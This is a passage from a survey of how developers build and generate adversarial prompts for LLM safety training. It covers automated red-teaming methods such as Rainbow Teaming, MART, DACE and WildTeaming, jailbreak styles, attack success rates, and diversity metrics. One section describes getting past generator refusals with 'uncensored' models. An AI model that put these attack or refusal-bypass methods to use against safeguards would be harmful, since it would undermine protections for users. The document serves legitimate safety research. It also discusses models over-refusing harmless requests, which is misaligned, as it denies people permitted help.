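| DeepSeek-3.2 | African languages | 19.3% | 20.3% | 19.8% |

The English rows are the most informative because the language stays the same while the content changes. All four models complied more often with the adapted prompts, so a test that only translated the originals would have missed many failures. But the adaptation sometimes changed more than the setting. For example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about what tactics schools use to cheat in Ugandan exams, which a journalist might also want to know.

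The newly written prompts don't allow a fair comparison either. Akinode and colleagues removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which made the set harder. The writers used local content but wrote in English rather than in local languages. The figures for African languages may also be less certain than the English ones, because GPT-4.1 judged the answers and agreed with native speakers on only about 65% of a sample.

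Seed prompts written for a particular country or region also reflect local policy. Azmi and colleagues expect a model to refuse to advocate the separation of any territory from Indonesia. Abed and colleagues put a quarter of their prompts in a category on Islamic and Arab culture, which covers religious accuracy and local customs as well as human rights in Arab countries. A developer with users in many countries has to decide whether such rules apply to everyone or only in one region. If they apply only in one region, the seed has to include the region, just as the seed for the question about explosions included the school setting.

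### Writing a good seed

Xie and colleagues gave their nine collectors, who were graduate students and scholars, half an hour of training and written guidelines. Each prompt had to be specific, which ruled out requests like "write something explicit". The prompts had to vary in theme and length, as real users' prompts do. The intention had to be clearly unsafe, and for most prompts refusing had to be the only safe response. The guidelines excluded the question "Why shall the human race not be eliminated?" because a model could answer it by defending the value of human life. Collectors could adapt any of 3,656 earlier prompts or write their own. Only 26 of the final 440 were identical to an earlier one.

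The guidelines also called for grammatical commands, so that only one thing would vary at a time. This seems unrealistic, since real users ask questions and misspell words, but Xie and colleagues later rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, including as a question, in slang, with misspellings and in other languages. Plain seeds suit this approach because slang in a seed may carry over to every variant. The Kazakh team, which didn't plan to rewrite its prompts, aimed for realism from the start. Its prompts average only 43 characters, and many describe a situation without asking anything.

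The rule about unsafe intentions should be applied to training data with care. SORRY-Bench measures refusals, so prompts with good safe answers would make its results less clear, but a training set needs such prompts to limit over-refusal. Some of the benchmark's own prompts also have good safe answers, including published examples such as a request for ways to lower high blood pressure and another for help with the lease on a house in New Jersey. They are included because the taxonomy covers medical and legal advice, which some developers may want to restrict. Using all 440 prompts as harmful seeds would teach the model to refuse ordinary questions.

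Innodata had subject experts write prompts in their own fields, basing some on passages from documents they found online. The team used a pilot of 200 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, to adjust its guidelines before the experts wrote the 5,000 prompts. Every prompt then went through a second review for quality and for whether it tested the intended harm. Nadeau and colleagues don't report how many prompts changed as a result.

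The procedure also missed an imbalance in the jailbreak set. Nearly all the prompts called for the standard refusal, so a model that gave it to everything would have scored 92% on the public version. Because checking prompts one at a time can't reveal this kind of problem, the procedure also needed a count of how many prompts belonged in each column of the grid.

### Choosing seeds by testing them

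Maple and colleagues built their benchmark, published in October 2026, from existing prompts. They started with about 12,000 public practice prompts from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark. They gave these to 12 models and used an automatic evaluator to judge the answers. In each of 11 harm categories, they kept the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from at least two models, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and took the top 75. They left out a twelfth category, specialised advice, because the policy there only requires a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

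Two human reviewers then chose 24 prompts per category, or 264 in total. They looked for a clear harmful aim and preferred short, direct, grammatical prompts that many jailbreak methods could transform.

Requiring two unsafe answers shows that a prompt can lead to harm, and ranking prompts by their number of safe answers leaves some safe behaviour for a jailbreak to break down. Together, these rules put prompts with exactly two unsafe answers and ten safe ones at the top of the list, so the selection is sensitive to the evaluator's mistakes. Maple and colleagues found that LLM judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, and two such errors would be enough to put a harmless prompt at the top. The reviewers probably caught most of these cases, since a harmless prompt has no clear harmful aim.

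The 264 seeds are a test set, and a developer choosing seeds for training would probably rank prompts differently. A prompt that ten of twelve models handle well is a good baseline for measuring jailbreaks, but training on it may improve a model very little. Prompts that the developer's own model fails on are likely to be more useful. The reviewers' preference for short, plain requests applies better to training, because a language model can expand such a request in many ways.

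## Generating more prompts with a language model

A language model can turn a small set of seed prompts into thousands with little further human work. People on K2's outsourced team still guided the model, but the methods in this section run as programs once someone has supplied seeds or categories and written the instructions. They differ mainly in how the program chooses what to generate next.

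### Expanding a list of examples

Most of these methods build on *Self-Instruct* (2022), which generated general instructions rather than harmful requests. The program keeps a pool of examples, starting with 175 that people wrote by hand, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a few examples at random from the pool.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for new ones.
3. Discard new examples that are poor or repetitive.
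4. Add the rest to the pool.

The model also writes the answers, and the researchers then fine-tune it on the finished dataset.

Suppose the pool contains the forged landlord email and the appeal for a flood charity that doesn't exist. The model might add a forged letter from a bank, and that letter could serve as an example in a later round. Eventually most of the examples come from the model, so the patterns in its writing become stronger.

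*Data Advisor* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) adapted this loop to safety data as a baseline for its own method. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote 10,000 harmful prompts, with five random examples to work from each time. Llama 2-Chat, which had safety training, wrote the answers. The team used different models because the prompts needed to cover many harms, while the answers had to be careful. They mixed this data with about 9,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter base models. On average, the share of safe answers rose by 41.5 percentage points on CatQA, a test of 550 harmful questions, and by 26.7 points on 700 questions from BeaverTails.

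Even the simplest loop helps a lot when a model has had no safety training, and people supply only the seed prompts and the instructions for the generator. But a generator shown five prompts at a time from a pool of 10,000 cannot take account of the rest, and nothing steers it towards harms missing from the pool.

### Starting from a taxonomy

Choosing topics first is one way to steer the generator. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) added this step to Self-Instruct. A model generates topics, a program removes duplicates, and the model then writes instructions for each remaining topic.

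*AART* (2023) applies a similar idea to adversarial testing, using what it calls recipes. According to *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a model lists topics, text formats such as emails or memos, and demographic groups. A person edits the lists, and a template combines one entry from each list into an instruction for the generator. Ten entries per list would give 1,000 combinations, so a few minutes of editing can affect hundreds of prompts. *AART*'s stated aim is to let machines find common problems while human red teamers look for rarer ones.

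To get more detail within each category, Kumar and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI started with a published taxonomy of six broad harms and 32 subcategories, and used a model to divide these into 320 narrower ones. Another model wrote blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts for each narrow category. From these texts, they extracted prompts in nine forms, including direct questions, role-play, stories and coding tasks.

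The intermediate texts add details that aren't in the taxonomy. For instance, an article about running a fake charity would probably mention opening a bank account, copying a real charity's website and choosing whom to ask for money. Each of these can become a separate prompt.

Five texts in each of four formats for 320 categories make 6,400 texts. Nine prompts from each text would make 57,600, more than the 51,000 that Kumar and colleagues report. People wrote the original taxonomy in an earlier project, and people also supplied descriptions and examples of the nine forms.

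The "attack success rate" is the share of categories in which at least one prompt drew an unsafe answer. For GPT-4o, it is 100% across the 32 subcategories. The team tested each model on 3,000 prompts, or about 11 for each of the 279 narrow categories in the evaluation. A narrow category therefore counts as a success for the attacker even if the model handles ten of the 11 prompts safely. By this measure, the prompts succeeded in 63.08% of the narrow categories for GPT-4o and 20.79% for Llama 3 8B.

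From this, a developer can see where a model has at least one weakness. Kumar and colleagues left fine-tuning to later work, so they didn't test whether training on the 51,000 prompts would fix any of these weaknesses.

### A supervisor that looks for gaps

A fixed taxonomy also doesn't adjust to what the generator produces. Wang and colleagues' main method adds a second role for a language model, the advisor, which keeps a short list of the harms covered so far. In each round, the advisor identifies a missing harm, the generator writes prompts about it, and the advisor updates the list. The advisor uses a list because the full dataset would soon be too long to include in a prompt.

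Wang and colleagues generated another 10,000 prompts this way and repeated the fine-tuning experiment, keeping the generator, the model that wrote the answers and the ordinary data the same. Safety scores rose by an average of 51.6 points on CatQA and 31.3 on BeaverTails, 10.1 and 4.6 points more than with the Self-Instruct baseline. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were also 1.6 points higher. Since both datasets were the same size, the gain probably comes from what the prompts covered.

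The advisor often made mistakes. It updated the list correctly 84% of the time, and only 75% of its suggestions were new harms. That share fell slightly, from 77% in the first 500 rounds to 71% in the last 500. A failed suggestion does little damage, however, because the generator still produces prompts and the advisor can suggest another harm in the next round.

People still write the seed prompts and the principles that set what the advisor looks for, in this case variety among harms. Those principles didn't cover over-refusal, and the tests didn't measure it. A model can do well on multiple-choice history questions and still refuse a harmless request, such as explaining how to kill a Python process.

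### Searching a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, treat prompt generation as a search for attacks that work. Their grid has ten harm categories along one side and ten attack styles, such as role-play or misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the most effective found so far for that combination. A model writes the first prompts from the category names, so the method needs no seeds. The program then repeats these steps:

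1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, for example one about planning a crime in the style of a role-play.
2. Pick a different cell, favouring those with weak prompts, for example fraud with misspellings.
3. Have a model rewrite the prompt for the new cell, changing first the harm and then the style.
4. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original's.
5. Send it to the target model. A judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the less safe answer keeps the cell.

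The search borrows this structure from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each kind rather than a single best solution. Fewer attacks succeeded when the team rewrote prompts only within their own cells, or wrote each one from scratch, than when it reused prompts across cells, so a trick that works for one harm is apparently a good starting point for another.

People choose the categories and styles, write the judge's instructions, and make a separate set of examples by hand for each style to give the rewriting model. This takes a fair amount of expert work, but the work doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

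After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers from Llama 2-chat 7B, as judged by GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against this model to obtain 1,500 prompts. They used 12 runs (1,200 prompts) for training and three (300 prompts) for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote the training answers, following a handwritten safety instruction. After SFT, the share of test prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt.

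The test prompts came from the same kind of search as the training prompts, with the same categories, styles and rewriting model. When the team ran a fresh search against the fine-tuned model, 39% of the resulting prompts succeeded, down from 92%. This is a much better estimate than the test prompts give of how the model would do against someone still looking for weaknesses. Success with a different automated attack also fell, from 14% to zero.

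Scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than a percentage point. But the training set contained only attacks, and none of the tests used harmless prompts that look dangerous. Lu and colleagues' experiments with such prompts suggest that over-refusal could have risen without showing up in these scores.

### Training an attacker and a target in turns

In the grid search, the target stays the same until the search is finished. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) updates the target during the process and trains the attacker as well. The attacker and the target both start as copies of Meta's LLaMA 65B, fine-tuned on general conversations.

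The team wrote about 2,400 attack prompts by hand and used 1,700 of them for training. The attacker model is first trained on pairs of handwritten prompts with the same harm category and style, learning to turn one into the other. In each round, the attacker writes variations on prompts that worked in the previous round, and the target model answers them. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training data for the attacker, and answers that score well on both measures become training data for the target.

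Once the seed prompts are ready, people only need to set the score thresholds. The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out handwritten attacks | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
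| The attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because only a tenth of the attacker's prompts still worked (last row). The attacker is trained on the prompts that succeed, and there were too few left to continue. The researchers suggest that going further would need human red teamers or other attack methods.

On the handwritten attacks, human raters found that the share of unsafe answers fell from 17.2% to 8.0%, a reduction of just over half, compared with 85% by the reward model's scores. The same reward model had selected the target's training answers, so the target may have learned to give answers that this particular model scores highly. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta trained with far more human-written data, gave unsafe answers to 4.2% of these prompts, according to the raters.

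Later work replaced SFT with reinforcement learning, which rewards each model for its output instead of giving it an answer to imitate. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses two problems with this approach. The attacker tends to keep using a few tricks that work, and the defender (the paper's term for the target) can become vulnerable again to attacks it had learned to resist.

The attacker takes a request from WildJailbreak, chooses one of 12 harm categories and one of 10 styles, and rewrites the request to match both. The styles come directly from Rainbow Teaming. Half of the 30,000 starting requests are harmless, and the attacker succeeds on these if it gets the defender to refuse. The defender therefore loses reward for refusing harmless requests as well as for giving unsafe answers.

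To keep the attacker from repeating itself, Yu and colleagues reward it for spreading its attacks across the grid. If $A$ is the archive of past successful attacks, $H(A)$ is the entropy of their distribution over the 120 cells, which is highest when every cell holds the same number. The bonus for a new attack $x$ is

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(A \cup \{x\}) - H(A)}{\max_b\,[H(A \cup \{x_b\}) - H(A)]}\right)$$

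where $x_b$ is an imaginary attack in cell $b$ (the formula here leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The top of the fraction is how much the new attack evens out the distribution, and the bottom is the most that any single attack could. An attack in the emptiest cell therefore earns the full bonus of 1, while one in a crowded cell earns nothing. An attack that fails earns only half of its bonus.

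The defender trains on a mixture of new attacks and old ones from the archive. For each archived attack, the program counts how often it has succeeded ($s$) and failed ($f$) and estimates its chance of success as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Both counts shrink by 10% each round, so old evidence loses weight. The program favours attacks that seem dangerous or that it has rarely tried. This replay works well at preventing forgetting. Without it, attacks archived around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time against the final defender, compared with 7.3% with it.

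The next table shows the success rate of 2,000 WildJailbreak attacks against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. MAGIC, an earlier method, also trains an attacker and a defender in turns, but without the coverage bonus or the replay.

| Judge | Original model | After MAGIC | After DACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard, also used in DACE's training | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
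| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

As with MART, the results look best under the judge that guided the training, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their near-zero figures are higher under other judges. DACE still makes the model far safer. Its lead over MAGIC on this test is less certain, since it is 21 points according to WildGuard but only half a point according to GPT-4o. Across several tests and two models, DACE had a lower attack success rate than MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons using these independent judges. The model also answered the same share of XSTest's safe prompts as before, 94.0% according to Qwen3Guard, so the harmless half of the requests seems to have kept it from refusing more of them.

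The defender remained weak against attacks spread over several messages, which DACE doesn't generate. On HarmBench, these attacks succeeded for 79.1% of the harmful requests, down from 94.9%.

The attacker is also useful on its own. When used in AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated search for jailbreaks, it succeeded on 15.0% of HarmBench requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.9% against GPT-5.5, compared with 6.9% and 10.0% for an untrained attacker. Neither commercial model was used in the training.

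DACE's archive holds up to 4,000 attacks that worked at some point, which a developer could use as prompts for SFT. The developer would still need target responses, which DACE doesn't supply because its defender learns from rewards.

### Mining tactics from real conversations

The grids above all contain styles that researchers thought of. *WildTeaming at Scale* instead takes its tactics from people who were trying to get past a chatbot's safety training. The researchers identified some tactics by hand in logged conversations, then had GPT-4 extract more. According to Kumar and colleagues, the logs came from LMSYS-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the harms came from the taxonomy behind Do-Not-Answer. A model then combined the tactics with harmful requests to write new attacks.

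A tactic here describes a move, such as presenting the request as fiction. The model can write new text for it every time, which avoids producing thousands of prompts from one template. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that use a model to help train itself, distinguishes between curating existing material and generating new data. WildTeaming does both, since it curates the tactics and generates the prompts.

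Users invent many of the tactics on their own, but researchers still supply the harm taxonomy and the first set of tactics. They also need access to a large number of conversations. The method can only find tactics that someone has already tried, so it will lag behind new ones.

Later projects have used the resulting dataset, WildJailbreak. DACE takes its 30,000 starting requests from that dataset and uses the dataset's attacks as a test. Before DACE's training, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 70.1% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 36.3% of 1,500 HarmBench attacks made with 15 published methods. The HarmBench attacks are older and many were tuned to other models, which may partly explain the gap.

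Kumar and colleagues object that WildTeaming covers many ways to disguise a request but few of the smaller steps that a harmful project involves. This fairly describes how the two methods differ, and a developer could combine them by using Kumar and colleagues' method to find requests and WildTeaming to disguise them.

### When the generator refuses

A model with safety training may refuse to write harmful prompts, even for a safety dataset. Kumar and colleagues had this problem when generating the texts from which they extracted their prompts. They tried two "uncensored" models, which other developers had modified to remove refusals, but both still refused many of the tasks. A third, with 10.7 billion parameters, complied often enough to be usable. Only this step needed an uncensored model, and ordinary Mistral models handled the subcategories, the writing instructions and the extraction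 of prompts. The team gives no refusal rates for any of these models, so it is hard to say how large the problem was.

Ge and colleagues largely avoided the issue by building their attacker from a model without dedicated safety training. A developer can do the same with a suitable base model and enough handwritten attacks to train it.

Yu and colleagues began with an ordinary assistant model, which refused too many of the harmful requests it was supposed to rewrite. Before starting reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned it on about 40,000 example rewrites from Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of them harmful. Gemini is a commercial model with safety training, but it evidently complied often enough to produce about 20,000 harmful rewrites.

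Skipping this warm-up made the final defender much weaker. As measured by Qwen3Guard, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.1% of the time without the warm-up, compared with 6.8% with it and 19.8% for MAGIC. Refusals are only part of the reason. The warm-up also teaches the attacker to declare its harm category and style in a fixed format, and the program can't calculate the coverage bonus without a valid declaration.

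### Repetition

Language models that generate prompts repeat the same few ideas. Kumar and colleagues complain that AART's prompts often use the same text format or begin with the same phrase, though they don't say how often.

Filtering removes repeated prompts only after they have been generated, so a lot of work can be wasted. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 83% of the data in Alpaca, a dataset made with Self-Instruct, was harmful to training and should be thrown away. Most later methods try to prevent repetition as well as remove it.

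Rainbow Teaming filters out about 24% of rewritten prompts because they are too similar to the prompts they came from. Without this filter, the search copies effective prompts into many cells. This raises the attack success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raises a score for how much the prompts overlap in wording from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter seems well worth using for training data despite the lower success rate, since a model learns little from near-copies of one attack.

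Data Advisor's gap-finding also made the wording more varied. In its prompts, 91.8% of eight-word sequences were distinct, while the Self-Instruct baseline did not exceed 42% at any sequence length measured.

Attacks can differ in wording but still share the same few ideas, however. MAGIC's attacks looked fairly diverse as text, but late in training they occupied only 46% of the cells in DACE's grid, while DACE's own attacks from the same stage occupied 88%. Much of DACE's coverage is due to its coverage bonus, since the archive covered only 35% of the grid in a version without it.

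Even so, DACE's attacker rarely used most of the cells it visited. Its late attacks had an entropy of 3.457, compared with 3.382 for MAGIC's. These values are equivalent to spreading the attacks evenly over about 32 and 29 cells respectively, though DACE's attacker visited many more. The archive, which discards attacks that stop working, was considerably more even, equivalent to about 74 cells.

### Drift from the category

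A generated prompt can also fall outside its intended category. In one of Ge and colleagues' published examples, the attacker was supposed to write a question about illegal activities. It instead wrote a hostile question that involved nothing illegal, asking a public figure why their tax cuts had been so lucrative for the upper class.

The damage depends on how the pipeline answers the prompt. MART keeps only answers that score well for both helpfulness and safety, so a plain refusal to discuss tax cuts would probably not enter the training data. If a pipeline automatically paired every generated prompt with a refusal, the same mistake would train the model to over-refuse.

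Data Advisor shows a different kind of drift, in the categories themselves. Its instructions tell the advisor to be creative and avoid words already on the list. After a few hundred rounds, it was proposing harms such as "Conceptual Discombobulation". The generator's prompt for this category asked how to challenge the foundations of a philosophical belief and cause confusion, which is a normal part of teaching philosophy. Wang and colleagues present the unusual categories as a strength, and some are, such as one about discrimination in hiring algorithms. But a program instructed to produce new names will keep doing so after it has run out of new harms, so somebody who knows the safety policy should read the list.

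Rainbow Teaming and DACE limit drift by fixing the categories in advance. In Rainbow Teaming's results, an attack counted as successful only if Llama Guard classified the answer as violating the category assigned to the prompt. The success rate was still 95%, so most of the prompts stayed on topic.

DACE adds the risk that the attacker could earn the coverage bonus by declaring a rare category and then writing something else. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier relabel 4,000 rewrites at each of three points in training. It agreed with the declared category and style for 94% to 96% of them, and agreement didn't decline over time. Mismatches were no more common in the cells with the largest bonuses, which suggests that they came from ambiguity between neighbouring cells rather than from the attacker exploiting the bonus.

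Yu and colleagues dropped sexual content from their grid because the judge repeatedly marked harmless prompts on the subject as unsafe. This kept bad labels out of the training, but it also left out a harm that real users ask about.

### Prompts that don't sound like users

Generated requests often make the writer's bad intentions explicit. Wang and colleagues print ten of Data Advisor's prompts, and in most of them the writer openly admits wanting to harm, deceive or upset someone. In all ten, the writer also asks the chatbot for suggestions, nearly always with "can you suggest" or "could you suggest". Counting distinct eight-word sequences doesn't detect this repetition, because the repeated phrase is only three words long.

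The generator probably states its harmful intent because it has been instructed to ask a chatbot for help with something harmful. A real fraudster would be more likely to ask for a polite payment reminder with a new account number. A model trained on the generated prompts may learn to react to the stated intent and miss harmful requests that don't state it.

Ge and colleagues found some evidence that training on unnatural prompts doesn't transfer well to other attacks. They compared their attacker with GCG, a method that appends an optimised and usually ungrammatical string of text to a request. These strings drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost much of their effect once the target had trained on them. The training also brought only mediocre improvement on handwritten attacks, apparently because the target had learned to recognise the strings.

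SAGE-RT adds details such as the writer's age, budget or location to make requests more specific. Kumar and colleagues don't compare these requests with real users' prompts, so it isn't clear whether the details make the requests more realistic or only longer.

Mining real conversations is the most direct remedy. The best evidence for it comes from the WildJailbreak experiments described earlier, in which training on disguised prompts also helped against jailbreak templates written by people. But the comparison was with a model trained on no disguised prompts. Measuring how much the real conversations contributed would require training another model on the same number of disguised prompts, with tactics invented by a language model.

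## What diversity means and how it is measured

Prompts in a dataset can differ in topic, wording, method of attack, language or culture, and the kind of user who might send them. A dataset can vary widely in one of these respects and hardly at all in another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers often call a dataset diverse without specifying which kind they mean.

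### Five kinds of diversity

The sets in this table are invented.

| Set of prompts | Varies in | Hardly varies in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifty different crimes, each beginning "Can you suggest a way to" | Topic | Wording |
| One request for a forged landlord email, reworded fifty times | Wording | Topic |
| The same request as a role-play, in a cipher and as a hypothetical | Attack method | Topic |
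| The same request in 44 languages | Language | Topic and culture |
| A question about mixing cleaning products, from a parent, a cleaner and a bored teenager | Kind of user | Topic |

The kind of user is easy to overlook because a prompt seldom reveals who wrote it. It matters when the right answer depends on who is asking, such as a chemist or a schoolchild asking about explosions. The usual measures can't show that a dataset was written for only one kind of user unless somebody records the intended user with each prompt.

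A dataset can also cover many languages while starting from few requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) started with 2,500 harmful English prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. A language model replaced the harmful words in each prompt with labelled slots, translated the template, paraphrased it twice in each language and filled the slots with new words. Some of these words were harmful and others harmless, and some named local groups or events. This produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, or roughly 740 for each original. The slots vary details, such as whom a discriminatory employer refuses to hire, but the underlying scenarios are still those of the original 2,500 prompts.

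Their tests also separate the effects of language and culture. With the rest of the wording held fixed, prompts with local names got unsafe answers about as often as prompts with generic names, but often for different requests. Fewer than half of the requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one version got one in both. The local details therefore revealed failures that translation alone missed. Adding more languages may matter less for training, because the safety of models fine-tuned on the data improved almost as much in languages it didn't contain as in those it did.

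### Counting categories

The simplest measure of topic diversity is the number of harm categories with at least one prompt. It ignores how many prompts each category has. Entropy takes this into account. If $p_i$ is the share of prompts in category $i$, and there are $k$ categories, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of categories. The second figure is easier to interpret. Ecologists use it for species, and *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a population with an effective number of $h$ is as diverse as one with $h$ equally common species.

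Suppose two sets of 100 prompts each cover ten categories. The first has ten prompts in each category, so every share is 0.1, the entropy is $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ and the effective number is 10. The second has 91 prompts about fraud and one in each of the other nine categories. Fraud contributes $0.91 \times 0.094 \approx 0.086$ to the entropy, and the other nine together contribute $9 \times 0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.414$. The total is 0.500, so the effective number is $e^{0.500} \approx 1.65$. A developer could truthfully report that either set covers ten categories, but by this measure the second is less diverse than a set split evenly between two categories.

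The same effect appears in real datasets, but it is smaller. Neuwinger and colleagues sorted their training prompts and a separate set of test prompts under five broad headings, and both sets cover all five. The effective number of headings, calculated from the shares they report and excluding prompts the labelling model couldn't place, is about 4.1 for the training prompts and 2.8 for the test prompts. More than half the test prompts fall under "harm and misuse", and most of the rest concern crime.

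The categories don't have to be topics. The coverage bonus in DACE, for instance, uses entropy over combinations of harm and attack style.

The result depends on the choice of categories. Splitting "fraud" into five types raises the effective number of categories without changing any prompts, and a harm missing from the taxonomy has no effect. Entropy also ignores differences within a category, so ten versions of one phishing email count the same as ten unrelated scams.

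Entropy also doesn't measure how different the categories are from one another. Su and colleagues use an older division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how far apart the categories are). The effective number depends on variety and balance but not disparity, so it would be the same for ten kinds of financial fraud as for ten unrelated harms.

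Some harms are more common or more serious than others, so a dataset doesn't necessarily need to cover them all evenly. It matters more that the training data has enough examples of the requests the model will face. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label training and test prompts by harm. The categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together made up 14% of it, but 39% of the test prompts. Malware and cyberattacks made up 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. The paper's curriculum, a planned order of training, still reduced harmful answers in that category from 24.2% to 3.8%, so a small share of the data can be enough for a model to learn from.

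### Comparing wording

Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in a set repeat one another's wording. *Texygen* (2018), a platform for testing text generators, includes it among its measures. BLEU was designed for machine translation and scores a text by how many of its short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each text in turn and uses all the others as its references. As *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) defines it, the score for a set $S$ is

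$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\ S \setminus \{s\})$$

where $S \setminus \{s\}$ is the set without text $s$. A lower score means more varied wording.

Three invented prompts show what it misses:

- **A:** How do I get into my neighbour's flat without the key?
- **B:** How do I get into my own flat without the key?
- **C:** What's a quiet way into the place next door when nobody's home?

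Prompts A and B share eight of their ten two-word sequences, so Self-BLEU would rate them as very similar, even though a model should help with B and probably not with A. A and C share none, so they would count as completely different despite asking for much the same thing. A dataset that rewords one request fifty times can therefore score as highly diverse without covering any new kind of harm.

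Translation has an even larger effect. Most languages share few words, so a low self-BLEU for a multilingual dataset is almost no indication of how many different requests it contains. Grammar can also inflate counts of distinct words, because in many languages the same noun takes different endings. Neuwinger and colleagues found that 71% of the terms filling their harmful slots were distinct, but only 64% were when they compared just the first five letters of each word.

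Self-BLEU scores also depend on the length of the word sequences compared. In *Texygen*'s results, text from the generator LeakGAN is more repetitive than text from TextGAN on two-word sequences (0.966 against 0.942) but less repetitive on three-word sequences (0.913 against 0.931). A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which lengths were used. Self-BLEU is also slow to calculate for a large dataset, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts.

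One way to avoid counting paraphrases as diversity is to use semantic entropy, which groups texts by meaning before calculating entropy. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) uses it to measure the diversity of adversarial behaviour, because ordinary measures overestimate diversity when the same meaning appears in different words. Ideally, prompts A and C would fall into one group. The accuracy of the measure depends on how well the model used for grouping identifies texts with the same meaning.

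### Comparing meaning

Embeddings offer another way to compare meaning. For prompts with embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which usually means that the texts have little in common. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives the cosine distance. The most popular measure of a whole dataset is the average distance over all pairs of its $n$ prompts:

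$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of prompt $i$.

This average can rate a repetitive set as more diverse than a varied one. A set with 50 copies each of two unrelated prompts has 4,950 pairs. Of these, 2,500 join one prompt to the other at a distance of 1, and the rest join identical copies at a distance of 0, so the average is 0.505. A set of 100 different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from every other, has a slightly lower average of 0.5.

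Two other measures get this comparison right. One takes the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and averages those. The other, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), extends the effective number to items that are partly alike. It puts all the pairwise similarities into a table $K$, divides the table by $n$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and play the role of category shares:

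$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

A score of $v$ means that the set is as diverse as $v$ completely dissimilar items.

| Set | Average distance over all pairs | Average distance to nearest neighbour | Vendi Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two prompts, 50 copies of each | 0.505 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 prompts, all 0.5 apart | 0.500 | 0.5 | About 19 |

Su and colleagues compared 21 measures based on embeddings. They built sequences of datasets in which only variety, balance or disparity increased, then checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. The average over all pairs did much worse on sentences from Wikipedia than on simulated data, and they advise against using this measure. Graph Entropy, which is calculated from a network built from the embeddings, did best overall. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared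 with 0.82 for nearest-neighbour distance and 0.77 for the Vendi Score. None of the measures responded to only one of the three components. The tests used single English sentences, so the ranking may not hold for jailbreaks that run to several paragraphs.

The embedding model determines what kind of diversity the score reflects. When Su and colleagues used a model trained to recognise writing style, the measures couldn't detect differences in topic. An embedding trained on topic can likewise miss differences in attack method. DACE's attacker covered far more of the grid than MAGIC's, but Yu and colleagues found almost the same average similarity between attacks for the two, 0.326 against 0.331.

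### Removing near-duplicates

Like the K2 team, many developers remove near-duplicates by keeping only one of any two prompts whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.9.

Such a filter can delete a useful borderline prompt. The simplest kind of embedding lists how often each word in the vocabulary occurs in a prompt. Prompts A and B have 11 words each and share ten, so their similarity is $10/(\sqrt{11}\times\sqrt{11}) \approx 0.91$. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would delete one of them. If it deletes B, the dataset keeps the refusal for the burglar but loses the helpful answer for the person who is locked out.

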